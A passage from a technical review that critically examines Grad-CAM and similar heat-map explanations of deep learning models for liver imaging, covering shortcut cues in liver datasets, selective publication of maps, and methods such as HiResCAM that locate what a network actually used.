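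Such maps can show that a network used different parts of the tumour in different images. They don't show which image mattered more, because rescaling gives each map a maximum of 1. To compare the images' importance, the researchers would have to put both maps on a common scale.

### Three-dimensional networks

Some MRI networks process the whole volume at once. Grad-CAM works on these networks with little change. Each feature map is a three-dimensional grid, and the method averages the gradient over the whole grid. The result is a three-dimensional heat map, which researchers cut into slices for printing.

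*Gd-EOB-DTPA-enhanced MRI radiological and deep learning radiomics models* (2026) describes a study of this kind in 331 patients from two centres. The study used a 3D Swin Transformer to predict before surgery whether an HCC was dual-phenotype, meaning that the tumour cells also carry markers typical of bile duct cancer. The paper shows the network's heat maps from above, from the front and from the side. According to the caption, the highlighted regions support the model's rationale. Agreement between the three views is not independent confirmation, because they all show the same heat map.

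The depth of the cells varies a lot between designs. A network that halved all three dimensions five times would reduce the 96 slices in the box of Mali and colleagues to three layers, each 80 mm thick. In *Interpretable prediction of macrotrabecular-massive HCC and recurrence-free survival*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a 3D Swin Transformer that was first trained on video clips and treats slices like video frames. In its standard form, it merges the slices in pairs, with no further reduction in depth, but reduces the width and height 32-fold. The cells are therefore wide and thin, and a side view of the map looks sharper from slice to slice than within each slice.

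Zhang, Wu and colleagues wanted to identify an aggressive type of HCC in 607 patients. They extracted features from three contrast phases separately, then combined them. They also drew class activation maps to show which regions of the tumour the networks used. But their final prediction came from a formula that combined the networks' score with four other inputs: a score based on measurements of tumour texture, two blood tests and the presence of fat in the tumour. A heat map can't show what those four inputs contributed, even if it is perfectly faithful to the network.

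### Inside a tile or across a slide

Researchers use "heat map" for two different pictures of a tissue slide. One is a Grad-CAM map of the areas within a single tile, and the other is a map of the whole slide in which each tile is coloured by a single value.

Faisal and colleagues made heat maps within tiles, and Kiani and colleagues built similar maps into their assistant for pathologists. For liver inflammation, Faisal and colleagues mapped the last block of a ResNet-50, whose 7 by 7 grid is in the table. For fibrosis, they used larger tiles, 160 µm wide, and a different network. Its standard final grid is 10 by 10, so each cell is also 16 µm wide. A trained pathologist then checked whether the heat matched known signs of tissue damage. For the intestine, they used gradients at the pixels instead, because of how they had built that network. The maps for the three tasks are therefore not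 all of the same kind, although the methods section describes them under one Grad-CAM heading.

A tile 112 µm wide covers a small fraction of a lobule, one of the units that make up the liver, which is 1 to 2 mm across. The tile's heat map can mark a swollen cell or a strand of collagen, but it can't show whether scar tissue connects one lobule to the next, which pathologists need to know when they stage fibrosis. Joining the maps of many tiles doesn't solve this. If the software rescales each map separately, the peak in a tile of healthy tissue is as red as the peak in a tile of cancer.

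A map across the slide instead shows which tiles the model assigned to which group. Beaufrère, Ouzir and colleagues (2024), in *Primary liver cancer classification from routine tumour biopsy*, drew maps of this type from needle biopsies. They cut the slides into tiles of 256 pixels (125 µm) and trained a network to separate tumour from normal tissue. They then used a clustering algorithm to sort the tumour tiles into two groups based on the network's features, without giving it the type of cancer. One group contained mostly tiles with features of HCC, and the other mostly tiles with features of cholangiocarcinoma.

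The colours in their maps are these group labels, and the diagnosis is the group with more tiles. In biopsies from a second hospital, it matched the pathologists' diagnosis in 25 of 26 cases of HCC and 13 of 15 cases of cholangiocarcinoma. A reader can check how the map leads to the diagnosis by counting tiles, which no Grad-CAM map allows. In tumours that combine both cancers, the share of HCC-like tiles ranged from 5% to 97%, and the map shows where each kind lies. It doesn't show why a tile was put in its group, so a spurious cue such as stain colour could affect the sorting and the map wouldn't show it.

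Other slide maps show attention weights. In these models, the network gives each tile a weight and combines the tiles in a weighted average. In the simplest case, the slide's score is

$$S = \sum_n a_n s_n$$

where $a_n$ is the weight of tile $n$ and $s_n$ is its own score for the diagnosis. Suppose a slide has two tiles. One has a weight of 0.7 and a score of −1 for HCC, and the other has a weight of 0.3 and a score of 4. The slide's score is −0.7 + 1.2 = 0.5, in favour of HCC. The attention map is brightest on the tile that counted against HCC. A map of the products $a_n s_n$ would show the contributions correctly, so a study should say which of these quantities its colours represent.

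### Networks that outline tumours

A segmentation network labels every pixel as tumour or not, so it produces thousands of scores where a classifier produces one. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of a single number, so a common solution is to add up the tumour scores of all the pixels the network labelled as tumour.

In *BCIW-Net*, Singh, Kampel and colleagues (2026) applied Grad-CAM to a network that outlines HCC on CT. They trained and tested it on arterial-phase images from 94 patients, after reducing them to 256 by 256 pixels. Its outlines had a mean Dice score of 78.68%. The Dice score measures overlap as twice the area shared by two outlines, divided by the sum of their areas. They published maps for six cases, in which the heat was strongest in or near the tumours that experts had marked.

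That result means less for a segmentation network than for a classifier. In BCIW-Net, the final step computes the tumour score of each pixel from the feature maps at that same pixel:

$$L_{ij} = \sum_k w_k F^k_{ij} + b$$

Now add up $L_{ij}$ over the set $M$ of pixels labelled as tumour and apply Grad-CAM to the feature maps $F^k$. The gradient is $w_k$ inside $M$ and zero outside it. If $M$ has $|M|$ pixels and the image has $Z$, the average gradient is $w_k |M|/Z$, and the heat map is

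$$\text{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \frac{|M|}{Z}\, w_k F^k_{ij} \right) = \frac{|M|}{Z}\, \text{ReLU}\left( L_{ij} - b \right)$$

Apart from the constant $b$, this is the network's tumour score for each pixel. The map repeats the segmentation in different colours, so it will match the outline even if the network used a shortcut to draw it.

A map from an earlier layer can add information, but its grid is coarser. The narrowest layer of BCIW-Net has 16 by 16 cells, each of which would be 22.5 mm wide on a 360 mm slice. Singh and colleagues say that their maps come from the final segmentation network but don't name the layer, so it is unclear how independent the maps are of the outlines. They warn that Grad-CAM doesn't give a causal explanation of the model's behaviour, and that the maps complement the measured results but do not validate them.

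### Which maps get published

Singh and colleagues call their six cases representative but, as is usual, don't describe how they chose them. Faisal and colleagues also applied Grad-CAM to "representative" test images, and Wang, Yang and colleagues show two patients for each type of tumour. An author who picks examples by hand can nearly always find good ones. If the heat map highlighted the lesion in only one patient in ten, a test set of 700 patients would still yield 70 convincing pictures.

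Examples of success also leave out the cases where a map would be most useful. BCIW-Net missed the tumour completely in 14 of 610 test slices that contained one and marked a tumour in 19 tumour-free slices, but none of the six published maps comes from these slices. Mali and colleagues did better, printing two unflattering maps beside the two good ones and adding more examples of correct and incorrect predictions in a supplement. Four maps are too few to establish their claim that scattered heat is associated with low confidence. They could test it by measuring how much of the heat falls inside the lesion outlines for every patient who has them.

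*Artificial intelligence for multi-time-point arterial phase contrast-enhanced MRI profiling to predict prognosis* presents Grad-CAM++ maps for eight patients with HCC, spread over two treatments and four risk classes. With so few examples, almost any pattern can seem to make sense. The paper treats heat on the tumours as proof that the model targeted the correct areas. In two of the risk classes, the heat extended over the whole liver, and the paper takes this as a sign that the condition of the liver affects prognosis. Both readings are medically plausible, but if heat on the tumour and heat away from it both count as support for the model, almost no map could have been evidence against it.

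Random selection would help, but only with enough maps. If the true failure rate were 39%, a study of six random patients would still find the heat on the lesion in all six about one time in 20, because 0.61 to the sixth power is about 0.05. With 60 random patients and no failures, the same reasoning rules out failure rates above about 5%.

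## Shortcuts in liver data and the heat maps that exposed them

When a heat map peaks somewhere unexpected, the reader has to decide whether anything there could have helped the network predict the label, which depends on how the researchers collected their scans. Liver data contain many such cues, and some are real evidence of disease.

### Where the cues come from

| Cue | Diagnosis it can go with | Why the two go together |
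|---|---|---|
| Surgical clips | Cancer that has spread or returned | Surgeons leave them behind when they remove a tumour |
| Bile duct stent | Cholangiocarcinoma | Doctors insert it to drain a blocked duct |
| Embolisation oil | HCC | Doctors inject it into the tumour with chemotherapy |
| Ablation cavity | HCC or metastasis | Destroying a tumour with heat leaves a dead area |
| Enlarged spleen | Cirrhosis | Scarring raises the pressure in the vein that drains the spleen |
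| Thick fat under the skin | Fatty liver disease | Obesity raises the risk |
| Scanner noise, contrast timing | Whatever a hospital sees most | Hospitals differ in both patients and settings |
| Large lesion | HCC | The HCCs in a collection are often more advanced than the other lesions |

Like the chest drain, objects left by treatment enter the body after the diagnosis. Embolisation oil shows up bright white on CT and can stay in a tumour for months. A network trained on scans of treated HCCs could learn to detect the oil, and would then fail on new patients, who haven't been treated. Researchers can avoid these cues by leaving out treated patients, provided the records are complete.

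Scanner differences are harder to spot. They become cues when hospitals differ in their mix of diagnoses, as the centres of Mali and colleagues did. Contrast timing can become a cue too if patients with suspected HCC get a dedicated liver scan and the comparison patients come from routine scans. Changing the network may not be enough to deal with this. Several design choices seemed to affect how well the fibrosis methods compared by Liu and colleagues carried over to a new centre, but none of them closed the gap alone. (Tissue slides carry similar signatures in their stain, which a later section covers.)

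At least one large project has flagged the risk of shortcut learning in its own data. The Liver Artificial Intelligence Consortium is collecting MRI scans of solid-looking liver lesions from ten centres in Europe, the US and Australia. BIGR's *Shortcut learning for AI-based liver lesion diagnosis on MRI*, an outline for a master's project at an imaging group in Rotterdam, attributes the risk to the variety of lesions, patients and MRI settings. It gives image acquisition artefacts as an example of what a model might use instead of the features a radiologist would look at. The student is to list the possible shortcuts, measure how far a simple model relies on them and test remedies, such as training the model on public datasets first. The project has no results yet.

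### HCCs that are larger than the other lesions

Lesion size is the best-measured cue in the table. Sarfati, Bône and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding the Classification of Hepatocellular Carcinoma on 3D CT-Scans*, compared two collections of CT scans. In the first, with 244 lesions, the HCCs averaged 19.3 mm in diameter and the other lesions 15.4 mm. In the second, with 1,012 lesions, the averages were 32.6 mm and 17.6 mm. They consider the second collection more typical, and point out that large HCCs are the easy cases because the tumour is already advanced.

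How well could a classifier do if it measured the diameter and ignored everything else? If the diameters follow a normal distribution in each group, with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, the AUC is

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left( \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}} \right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the first collection both standard deviations are 5.6 mm, which gives an AUC of about 0.69. In the second they are 14.8 mm for HCCs and 12.7 mm for the rest, which gives about 0.78. These are rough figures, because real lesion sizes are skewed.

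Sarfati and colleagues trained five standard networks on the first collection. The AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.68 on that collection and from 0.64 to 0.78 on the second, so by this estimate none of the networks did better than measuring lesion size alone. All five scored higher on the collection they had not been trained on, which is the reverse of what usually happens. Sarfati and colleagues attributed this to the larger size gap in the second collection. The networks had easy access to size because one of their input channels was the outline of the lesion.

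Other teams have reported much higher scores with the same designs. A ResNet-18 reached an AUC of 0.958 elsewhere but only 0.588 on the first collection, and another network dropped from 0.92 to 0.644. Sarfati and colleagues attribute the lower scores to both the difficulty of their small lesions and the small number of scans. The comparison can't separate these two causes, but it does show that an AUC is hard to interpret without the lesion sizes.

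Lesion size is one of the LI-RADS features, and a larger lesion is more likely to be HCC, so size isn't a plainly spurious cue. But the strength of the association depends on which patients the researchers included. A network that has learned "large means HCC" from a collection with a 15 mm gap will do worst on small HCCs, which doctors most want to catch.

### Is cirrhosis a spurious cue?

Cirrhosis raises a similar difficulty. Most HCCs grow in cirrhotic livers, and a nodule in a cirrhotic liver is more suspicious than the same nodule in a healthy one. Radiologists take this into account, since LI-RADS applies only to patients at high risk of HCC. It is therefore reasonable for a network to give some weight to the state of the surrounding liver.

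It becomes a problem when the network uses cirrhosis instead of examining the lesion. Suppose 80% of the HCC patients in a dataset have cirrhosis, against 20% of the comparison patients, and a network responds to nothing else. A random HCC patient scores above a random comparison patient when the first has cirrhosis and the second doesn't. Ties count as half:

$$\text{AUC} = 0.8 \times 0.8 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8) = 0.80$$

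The network achieves that respectable score without using any information from the tumour. In a clinic that monitors people with cirrhosis, every patient has the cue, so the network gives them all the same score and the AUC drops to 0.5. The network would also tend to miss HCC in the minority of patients who develop it without cirrhosis.

Whether cirrhosis counts as a shortcut depends on the network's task. A network that stages fibrosis should detect it. For a network that classifies lesions, cirrhosis is information about the patient, and the network also needs information from the lesion. The choice of training data can make cirrhosis less useful as a shortcut. Sarfati and colleagues trained on patients who had risk factors for HCC, so those factors could do little to separate the two groups. A heat map is little help in detecting reliance on cirrhosis, because a network that relied on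 it would still highlight the liver, as expected.

### Heat on the mediastinum

The heat maps that have raised suspicion show heat outside the liver. In *Deep learning-based detection of liver disease using MRI*, Pinnock, Hu and colleagues (2021) trained networks to tell people with cirrhosis from healthy volunteers, using scans from 18 patients with stable cirrhosis and 13 volunteers. Everyone went through the same scanner, so the networks could not rely on differences between scanners. The slices were coronal, showing the body from the front, so they included the heart and part of the chest above the liver. A radiologist outlined the liver, the spleen and the blood vessels of the abdominal organs by hand.

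The team trained three versions of the network on 19 participants and tested them on the other 12, five volunteers and seven patients. One version received only the images, one received only the outlines, and one received both. The image version classified 11 of the 12 people correctly and mistook one volunteer for a patient. Adding the outlines did not improve the results.

Pinnock and colleagues then made Grad-CAM maps of individual images. When the network correctly recognised cirrhosis, the heat lay mostly on the liver and spleen. When it wrongly classified a healthy image as cirrhosis, there was less heat on the spleen and more on the mediastinum, the middle of the chest, which contains the heart. In the version that also received the outlines, the mediastinum contributed much less to these errors.

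They conclude that the image version gave the mediastinum a lot of weight in its false positives, and that the outlines overcame this. The maps changed, but the overall accuracy did not. If the heart had been misleading the network, one would expect some of the errors to disappear along with the heat, although a test set with five volunteers left little room for improvement to show. The false-positive images came from at most those five people, so an oddity in one person's chest could explain the pattern.

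The heat maps may also be too coarse to separate the heart from the liver. The network, MobileNetV2, normally ends in a 7 by 7 grid for images of this size. If the maps came from that layer, each cell covers 50 mm of the 350 mm image. The heart rests on the diaphragm directly above the liver, so a single cell can contain parts of both. Nobody masked the mediastinum and ran the network again, so it remains unknown whether the suspicious heat reflected a shortcut.

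The version that received only the outlines could use the shape, size and position of the organs and vessels, but not brightness or texture. It still classified nine of the 12 people correctly, an accuracy of 0.75, recognising six of the seven patients but only three of the five volunteers. This is weak evidence on its own, because someone tossing a coin would get nine or more right about 7% of the time. But the result makes medical sense, since cirrhosis changes the shape of the liver and enlarges the spleen.

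Pinnock and colleagues see the result as a possible route to a classifier that doesn't depend on the scanner. But if the outline alone can support a diagnosis, a reader can't tell from heat on the liver whether the network used the scarred tissue or just the shape of the organ.

### The spleen as a real sign

A heat map that highlights the spleen is easier to defend than one that highlights the heart. Yin, Yakar and colleagues (2021), in *Liver fibrosis staging by deep learning*, expected heat on the spleen. They argued that because fibrosis affects the whole body, a network might find useful information outside the liver. Their network, trained on CT scans of the upper abdomen from 252 patients, reached an AUC of 0.88 for cirrhosis and 0.92 for separating the three most severe of five stages from the rest.

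Three radiologists inspected the Grad-CAM maps. In patients without fibrosis, 91.0% of the maps had heat on the surface of the liver but not in its centre. In patients with cirrhosis, 76.4% had heat on both the liver and the spleen, mainly in their central parts. Cirrhosis can enlarge the spleen and cause small iron-containing nodules to form in it, so heat outside the liver was not enough reason to dismiss this network as relying on a shortcut.

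The comparison group is a better reason for caution. People with healthy livers rarely have a biopsy, so Yin and colleagues added patients whom the emergency department had scanned to rule out injuries. The paper lists tissue samples only for the 118 patients with fibrosis, which suggests that most or all of the 134 without it came from the emergency department. Emergency scans can differ from planned ones in ways unrelated to the liver. The patient may be lying on a spinal board, have monitoring leads on the chest, or be unable to raise their arms, which causes streaks across the abdomen. All the scans were in the portal venous phase, but the exact timing may have differed too.

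A network could use any of these to separate the two groups, and nobody tested whether the maps would have shown it. A board or a lead would probably have shown up as a separate area of heat. But streaks cross the liver, and a few seconds' difference in timing changes the brightness of the liver and the spleen, so a timing cue would also produce heat on those two organs.

Yin and colleagues recommend that developers train on the whole upper abdomen instead of the liver alone. They base this advice on the heat maps, since they didn't train a liver-only network for comparison. They do cite another team's liver-only network, which reached AUCs of 0.95 to 0.97 on different patients.

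### Fat under the skin

Two studies did make that comparison for fatty liver disease, a build-up of fat in the liver that can progress to inflammation, scarring and finally cirrhosis. Both had the same lead researcher and used scans from the UK Biobank, a health study that has scanned tens of thousands of volunteers.

The networks in both studies received two kinds of MRI map. A proton density fat fraction (PDFF) map shows the share of fat at each pixel. A T1 map shows each pixel's relaxation time, a magnetic property of tissue that tends to rise with scarring and inflammation.

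In *Identifying Nonalcoholic Fatty Liver Disease and Advanced Liver Fibrosis from MRI*, Al-Belmpeisi and colleagues (2025) used networks to sort people into three groups. Their best models had an AUC of 0.99 for healthy livers, 0.98 for fatty livers and only 0.67 for advanced fibrosis. Performance fell when they cut the images down to the liver. They concluded that the networks had been using features outside the liver in the full images, which they consider undesirable when the goal is to find signs of disease in the liver itself.

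By contrast, in *Deep Learning for Liver Disease Stratification*, Al-Belmpeisi, Sundgaard and colleagues (2026) reported AUCs of 0.89 for healthy livers, 0.96 for fatty livers and 0.79 for inflamed fatty livers with significant fibrosis, and found that masking everything but the liver had little effect on performance. They say that the mask focused the network on relevant parts of the liver and prevented it from using features elsewhere, such as the fat under the skin.

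It is easy to see how a network could come to use that fat without ever learning it as a separate cue. Take an invented network with one filter, whose response at each point of a PDFF map is simply the share of fat there, followed by global average pooling. Suppose the liver fills 20% of the image and is 10% fat, while the layer under the skin fills another 20% and is 90% fat. The mean of the feature map is

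$$0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.02 + 0.18 = 0.20$$

so nine tenths of the score comes from under the skin. Another person has a healthy liver with 2% fat and a slightly thicker layer that fills 25% of the image. That person gets 0.004 + 0.225 = 0.229, a higher score for fatty liver than the person who has it. A real network has many filters and can learn to tell the liver from its surroundings, but training has to teach it to do so. A mask does the job in advance.

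Masking lowered performance in the first study but barely changed it in the second. One possible reason is that the first study looked for advanced fibrosis and the second for inflammation with significant fibrosis. The labels may matter even more. The first study used blood markers to assess its groups, and it cites the NAFLD fibrosis score, which combines blood tests with age and body mass index. If that score helped decide who counted as having advanced fibrosis, then the label partly reflected body fat, and hiding the fat was bound to lower performance.

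The two results are less contradictory than they look, because masking measures how much a network needs the rest of the image, not how much it uses it. If the fat under the skin and the fat in the liver carry much the same information, a network that sees both may rely on either. When the fat under the skin is masked, the network can learn to use the liver fat instead, with little loss in performance. So the unmasked network in the 2026 study could have relied heavily on subcutaneous fat, even though masking had only a small effect. The drop in the 2024 study doesn't prove a shortcut either, since the mask would also have hidden any real signs elsewhere in the image, such as an enlarged spleen.

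Neither study documents a success for Grad-CAM. The abstract of the 2026 paper describes where the model's attention went but doesn't name the method used to measure it. The 25 references of *Identifying Nonalcoholic Fatty Liver Disease and Advanced Liver Fibrosis from MRI* include no paper on saliency methods, so its conclusion may rest entirely on the loss of performance. Still, these researchers went further than most by changing the input. They tested everything outside the liver at once. Testing the fat under the skin separately would require a mask that hides only that fat.

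Subcutaneous fat has a real connection with fatty liver, as cirrhosis does with HCC. But a doctor can already see whether a patient is overweight and orders the scan to learn about the liver. A network that mostly estimates body fat gives the doctor no new information, and it will be wrong about thin people with fatty livers.

### Heat at the edges of the image

In other studies, heat maps are the only check for shortcuts. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Diagnosis and Staging of Liver Cirrhosis* (Savaş, 2025) graded cirrhosis as mild, moderate or severe, using 6,702 MRI slices from 318 patients with cirrhosis in a public collection. Savaş divided the slices into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. The best network, a VGG16, averaged 96.45% accuracy.

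The paper shows 27 Grad-CAM maps, nine from each of three rounds out of ten. In the round with the lowest accuracy, the heat for mild cirrhosis was mostly near the edges of the image. In a round with middling accuracy, some maps for moderate cirrhosis had strong heat in the corners or elsewhere outside the liver. The heat for severe cirrhosis was more central in all three rounds.

Savaş interprets the heat at the edges as a sign that the network uses more superficial structures in mild disease, and the heat in the corners as a sign of uncertainty about moderate disease. The corners of an abdominal MRI scan usually show only air. If a network does use them, the more likely explanations are noise, the position of the body in the frame or something else about how the scan was made.

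The way Savaş split the data suggests another candidate. Savaş assigned the slices to the ten parts at random, regardless of patient. Each patient had 21 slices on average, so about 19 of them would be in the training set when any of the others were tested. Neighbouring slices from the same person look very alike and share an outline, a position and a severity grade. A network could do well by recognising the patient, and the body's outline would help it do so. Savaş acknowledges that the overlap may have inflated the results.

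This would explain both the heat at the edges and the high accuracy, but it is only a guess. Savaş did not cover the edges to see whether the predictions changed, and no radiologist reviewed the maps. The paper acknowledges this among its limitations, yet its list of contributions includes "Clinically validated interpretability via Grad-CAM". It also highlights that the heat was more concentrated in the round with the highest accuracy, but accuracy ranged only from 95.08% to 97.91% across the three rounds, and nine maps from each are too few to establish a trend.

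The same paper has no heat maps for a second network, which separated cirrhotic from healthy livers with 96.92% accuracy. Maps might have been more useful for this network than for the first. Women made up 62% of the healthy group and 40% of the patients with cirrhosis, so any feature that distinguishes women's bodies from men's would have helped the network a little. The scans also came from three types of scanner, and Savaş made no specific correction for the differences.

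### Heat outside the liver in alcohol-related disease

A study can avoid patient overlap between its training and test sets and still leave the same question open. In *An Attention-Residual Hybrid CNN for CT-Based Multiclass Classification of Alcohol-Related Liver Disease*, Karabulut and colleagues sorted CT images into four groups: alcoholic hepatitis, alcoholic cirrhosis, cirrhosis from hepatitis B, and healthy people about to donate part of their liver. Each group had 36 people, with 40 images per person, ten from each of four contrast phases. All of a person's images went into the same set. The network classified 1,115 of the 1,120 test images correctly, or 99.55%.

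That figure is remarkably high for a task that radiologists find difficult, so it deserves some suspicion. The 1,120 images came from only 28 people, seven per group, so the test was much smaller than the image count suggests. The researchers calculated the accuracy's confidence interval, 99.11% to 99.91%, by resampling, and they caution that images from the same person are not independent. The donors may be another weakness, because they were scanned as part of a donor assessment. If the hospital scans donors differently from patients, the network could pick up on that difference.

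In the Grad-CAM maps of correctly classified images, the heat was mostly on the liver and its surroundings, but in some it extended beyond that area. In several misclassified images it was spread more widely. Karabulut and colleagues suggest that features outside the liver may have contributed to the errors. They also say that the maps give no causal explanation and that they used them only as a visual aid. Some of the heat outside the liver could well reflect real signs of disease, because patients with advanced cirrhosis often have fluid in the abdomen and an enlarged spleen, and donors have neither.

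The researchers did alter the images, but to test how well the network coped with poor image quality. They changed the brightness and contrast, added noise and blurred the images. Accuracy stayed above 99% with lower brightness or contrast, but fell to 91.16% with noise and to 67.95% with blurring. The network evidently depends on fine detail, which could be the texture of a scarred liver or the grain that a particular scanner or setting leaves in an image. The researchers blurred the whole image, so the result doesn't show where that detail lies. Blurring only the liver, and then only the rest of the image, would have helped locate it.

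### Have heat maps caught surgical clips?

Karabulut and colleagues also excluded patients who had already had part of their liver removed, which eliminated most of the network's chances to learn from surgical clips. Few liver studies mention clips, although there are good reasons to expect them to cause problems.

Surgeons use clips to close blood vessels and bile ducts when they remove part of the liver. *Migration of non-absorbable polymer clips in hepato-biliary-pancreatic surgery* describes a bile duct tumour operation in which surgeons placed polymer clips on several ducts and vessels, and a metal clip on the gallbladder artery. A later CT scan showed two of the polymer clips at the start of the small intestine, with a metal clip nearby. So a clip from liver surgery may be outside the liver when the patient is scanned.

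Metal clips also affect the image well away from the clip. *Novel biodegradable magnesium alloy clips compared with titanium clips for hepatectomy* shows CT scans of rats just after liver surgery, in which strong streaks radiate from a titanium clip but few from a magnesium one. A network could learn to respond to the streaks, and the heat would then lie across the liver instead of on the clip.

A surgical clip is likely to work as a shortcut in a dataset that compares people whose cancer has returned after surgery with people who have never had an operation. It is less likely to do so if many people in both groups have had their gallbladder removed, because that operation also commonly leaves clips.

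Even so, no known liver study has used Grad-CAM to catch a classifier relying on surgical clips. The clip in the earlier worked example was invented, and the danger is plausible but inferred from other fields. Liver networks may rarely learn from clips. It may also be that few researchers have looked, and they could easily have missed the problem because heat-map cells are 30 to 50 mm wide and each study publishes only a handful of maps.

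The nearest documented parallel comes from X-rays of the arm. X-rays often carry a label that marks the left or right side or identifies the radiographer. Like a clip, the label is small, bright and irrelevant to the diagnosis. Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels* describes how Paul Yi of the University of Maryland and collaborators investigated whether networks use these labels. They trained three networks of the same design, DenseNet-121, to separate normal from abnormal X-rays, using 40,561 images of wrists and other parts of the upper limb. One network received the original images, one received images with a black box over the label, and one received only the labels.

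A radiologist then examined 500 heat maps for each network. With the original images, the heat was on the label in 89% of them. With the labels covered, it was on bones and other anatomy in 91%. (The article doesn't name the method behind the maps.)

Given only the labels, the third network reached an AUC of 0.638, which is poor but better than guessing, so the labels carried some information. Some labels must have been more common on abnormal images, perhaps because certain radiographers or rooms handled more of the injured patients. None of the liver studies above measured what a suspected cue could predict on its own. Pinnock and colleagues came closest when they tested the outlines, but their maps had highlighted a different cue.

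Covering the labels raised the AUC from 0.844 to 0.857, even though the original network's heat had fallen on the labels in nearly nine out of ten maps. The labels had hindered the network more than they had inflated its performance, and the ordinary accuracy figures did not show this.

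## When Grad-CAM highlights places the model did not use

When a heat map highlights an area away from the disease, the network may have used something there, or the map may be highlighting an area the network did not use. This error can occur in networks that don't pool their feature maps, because Grad-CAM averages the gradients.

### How averaging misplaces heat

Take an invented network with a single filter, which responds equally strongly to a liver lesion at the top left of a scan and to the spleen at the bottom right. The network doesn't pool its feature map, and its final layer gives each cell a weight of its own:

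$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad w = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

The score is 2 × 3 + 0 × 3 = 6, all of it from the lesion. The spleen's cell has a weight of zero, so the score would still be 6 if the filter did not respond there.

The gradient for each cell is simply its weight. Grad-CAM averages the four gradients, (2 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5, and multiplies the whole feature map by the result:

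$$L = 0.5 \times \begin{bmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 1.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.5 \end{bmatrix}$$

Rescaling turns both peaks into 1. A radiologist would see two equally red patches and might reasonably suspect the network of using the spleen.

Averaging can also hide whether a region raised or lowered the score. If the spleen's weight were −1, the spleen would lower the score from 6 to 3. The average gradient would be 0.25, and Grad-CAM would still highlight the spleen as strongly as the lesion. If the spleen's weight were −3, the average gradient would be −0.25. Every value in the map would then be negative or zero, and ReLU would set the whole map to zero, even though the lesion still added 6 to the score.

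### HiResCAM and its guarantee

HiResCAM, the remedy from Draelos and Carin, skips the averaging and multiplies each cell by its own gradient:

$$H^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial S^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\, A^k_{ij}$$

In the first example this gives 2 × 3 = 6 for the lesion and 0 × 3 = 0 for the spleen:

$$H = \begin{bmatrix} 6 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

Unlike LayerCAM, HiResCAM keeps the negative gradients.

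The guarantee holds for a network with one linear layer after its last convolutional layer, provided the map comes from that convolutional layer. The class score of such a network is

$$S^c = \sum_{i,j} \sum_k w^{kc}_{ij} A^k_{ij} + b^c$$

where $b^c$ is the bias. The gradient for a cell is its weight $w^{kc}_{ij}$, so $H^c_{ij}$ is exactly what that location added to the score, and the cells add up to the whole score apart from the bias. With several linear layers, or at an earlier layer, the proof no longer applies. Draelos and Carin knew of no gradient-based method with such a guarantee for every network, so for sensitive uses they recommend choosing a network that meets the conditions.

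The researchers tested Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on photographs of 20 kinds of object, using versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without global average pooling. The distance between the Grad-CAM map and the locations the network used ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. HiResCAM's distance was always zero, but only because its map defines the correct answer for these networks. The distances confirm that Grad-CAM's maps differ from the locations the networks used, but it is hard to tell from them how much heat is misplaced on a picture.

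Draelos and Carin showed online workers 250 pairs of maps, one from Grad-CAM and one from HiResCAM, without saying which was which. For most kinds of object, the workers found the Grad-CAM map bigger, rounder and more focused on the object. For dogs, they judged Grad-CAM more focused 53% of the time and HiResCAM 26% of the time. Grad-CAM also matched the objects' outlines slightly better. On the ResNet, its mean intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together, was 31.8%, against 29.1% for HiResCAM. So people preferred the map that was wrong about the network, and it also scored higher on a standard measure of overlap.

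Grad-CAM can also highlight places in a medical image that the network did not use. Draelos and Carin show two chest CT examples in which a network predicted lung abnormalities. HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, whereas Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall. Someone checking for shortcuts with Grad-CAM would have had reason to distrust the network. Two examples don't show how often this happens.

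### Heat in a region the network cannot see

Taimeskhanov and colleagues studied the extreme case, in which part of the image can't affect the score. Their theorem concerns a small network with one convolutional layer, a pooling step that keeps the largest value in each block of cells, and one linear layer. They set every weight for the lower half of the pooled maps to zero and drew the other weights and the filters at random, as at the start of training. If there are more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is above zero wherever the image isn't black, including in the half that can't affect the score.

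Much of this effect comes from ReLU. With random weights, the weighted sum at an ignored location is as likely to be negative as positive. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the average over many random networks is positive.

The theorem gives no definite result for trained networks, so Taimeskhanov and colleagues trained one. They used a version of VGG16, a larger relative of VGG11, whose last feature maps have 14 by 14 cells. They permanently zeroed all the weights connecting the bottom nine rows to the next layer. Filters near the boundary still reach into the image below it, so only the bottom 54 of 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the image, had no influence on the score. The network still worked well. On a benchmark of 1,000 categories, the correct answer was among its top five guesses 87.0% of the time, compared with 90.4% without this change.

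They then made two sets of 100 test images, each with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the unseen strip. They made one set by joining pieces of real photographs and the other with an image generator. The score for each heat map is the square root of the sum of squared values in the strip, as a percentage of the same quantity for the whole map.

| Method | Joined photographs | Generated images |
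|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

A score of 22.7 means that about 5% of the squared heat lay in the strip, so these scores should not be read as percentages of the heat. A uniform map would score 49. Grad-CAM concentrated on the visible animal, but it also put some heat on an animal that could not have affected the answer. A liver network that relied on one of two similar lesions could produce the same kind of map.

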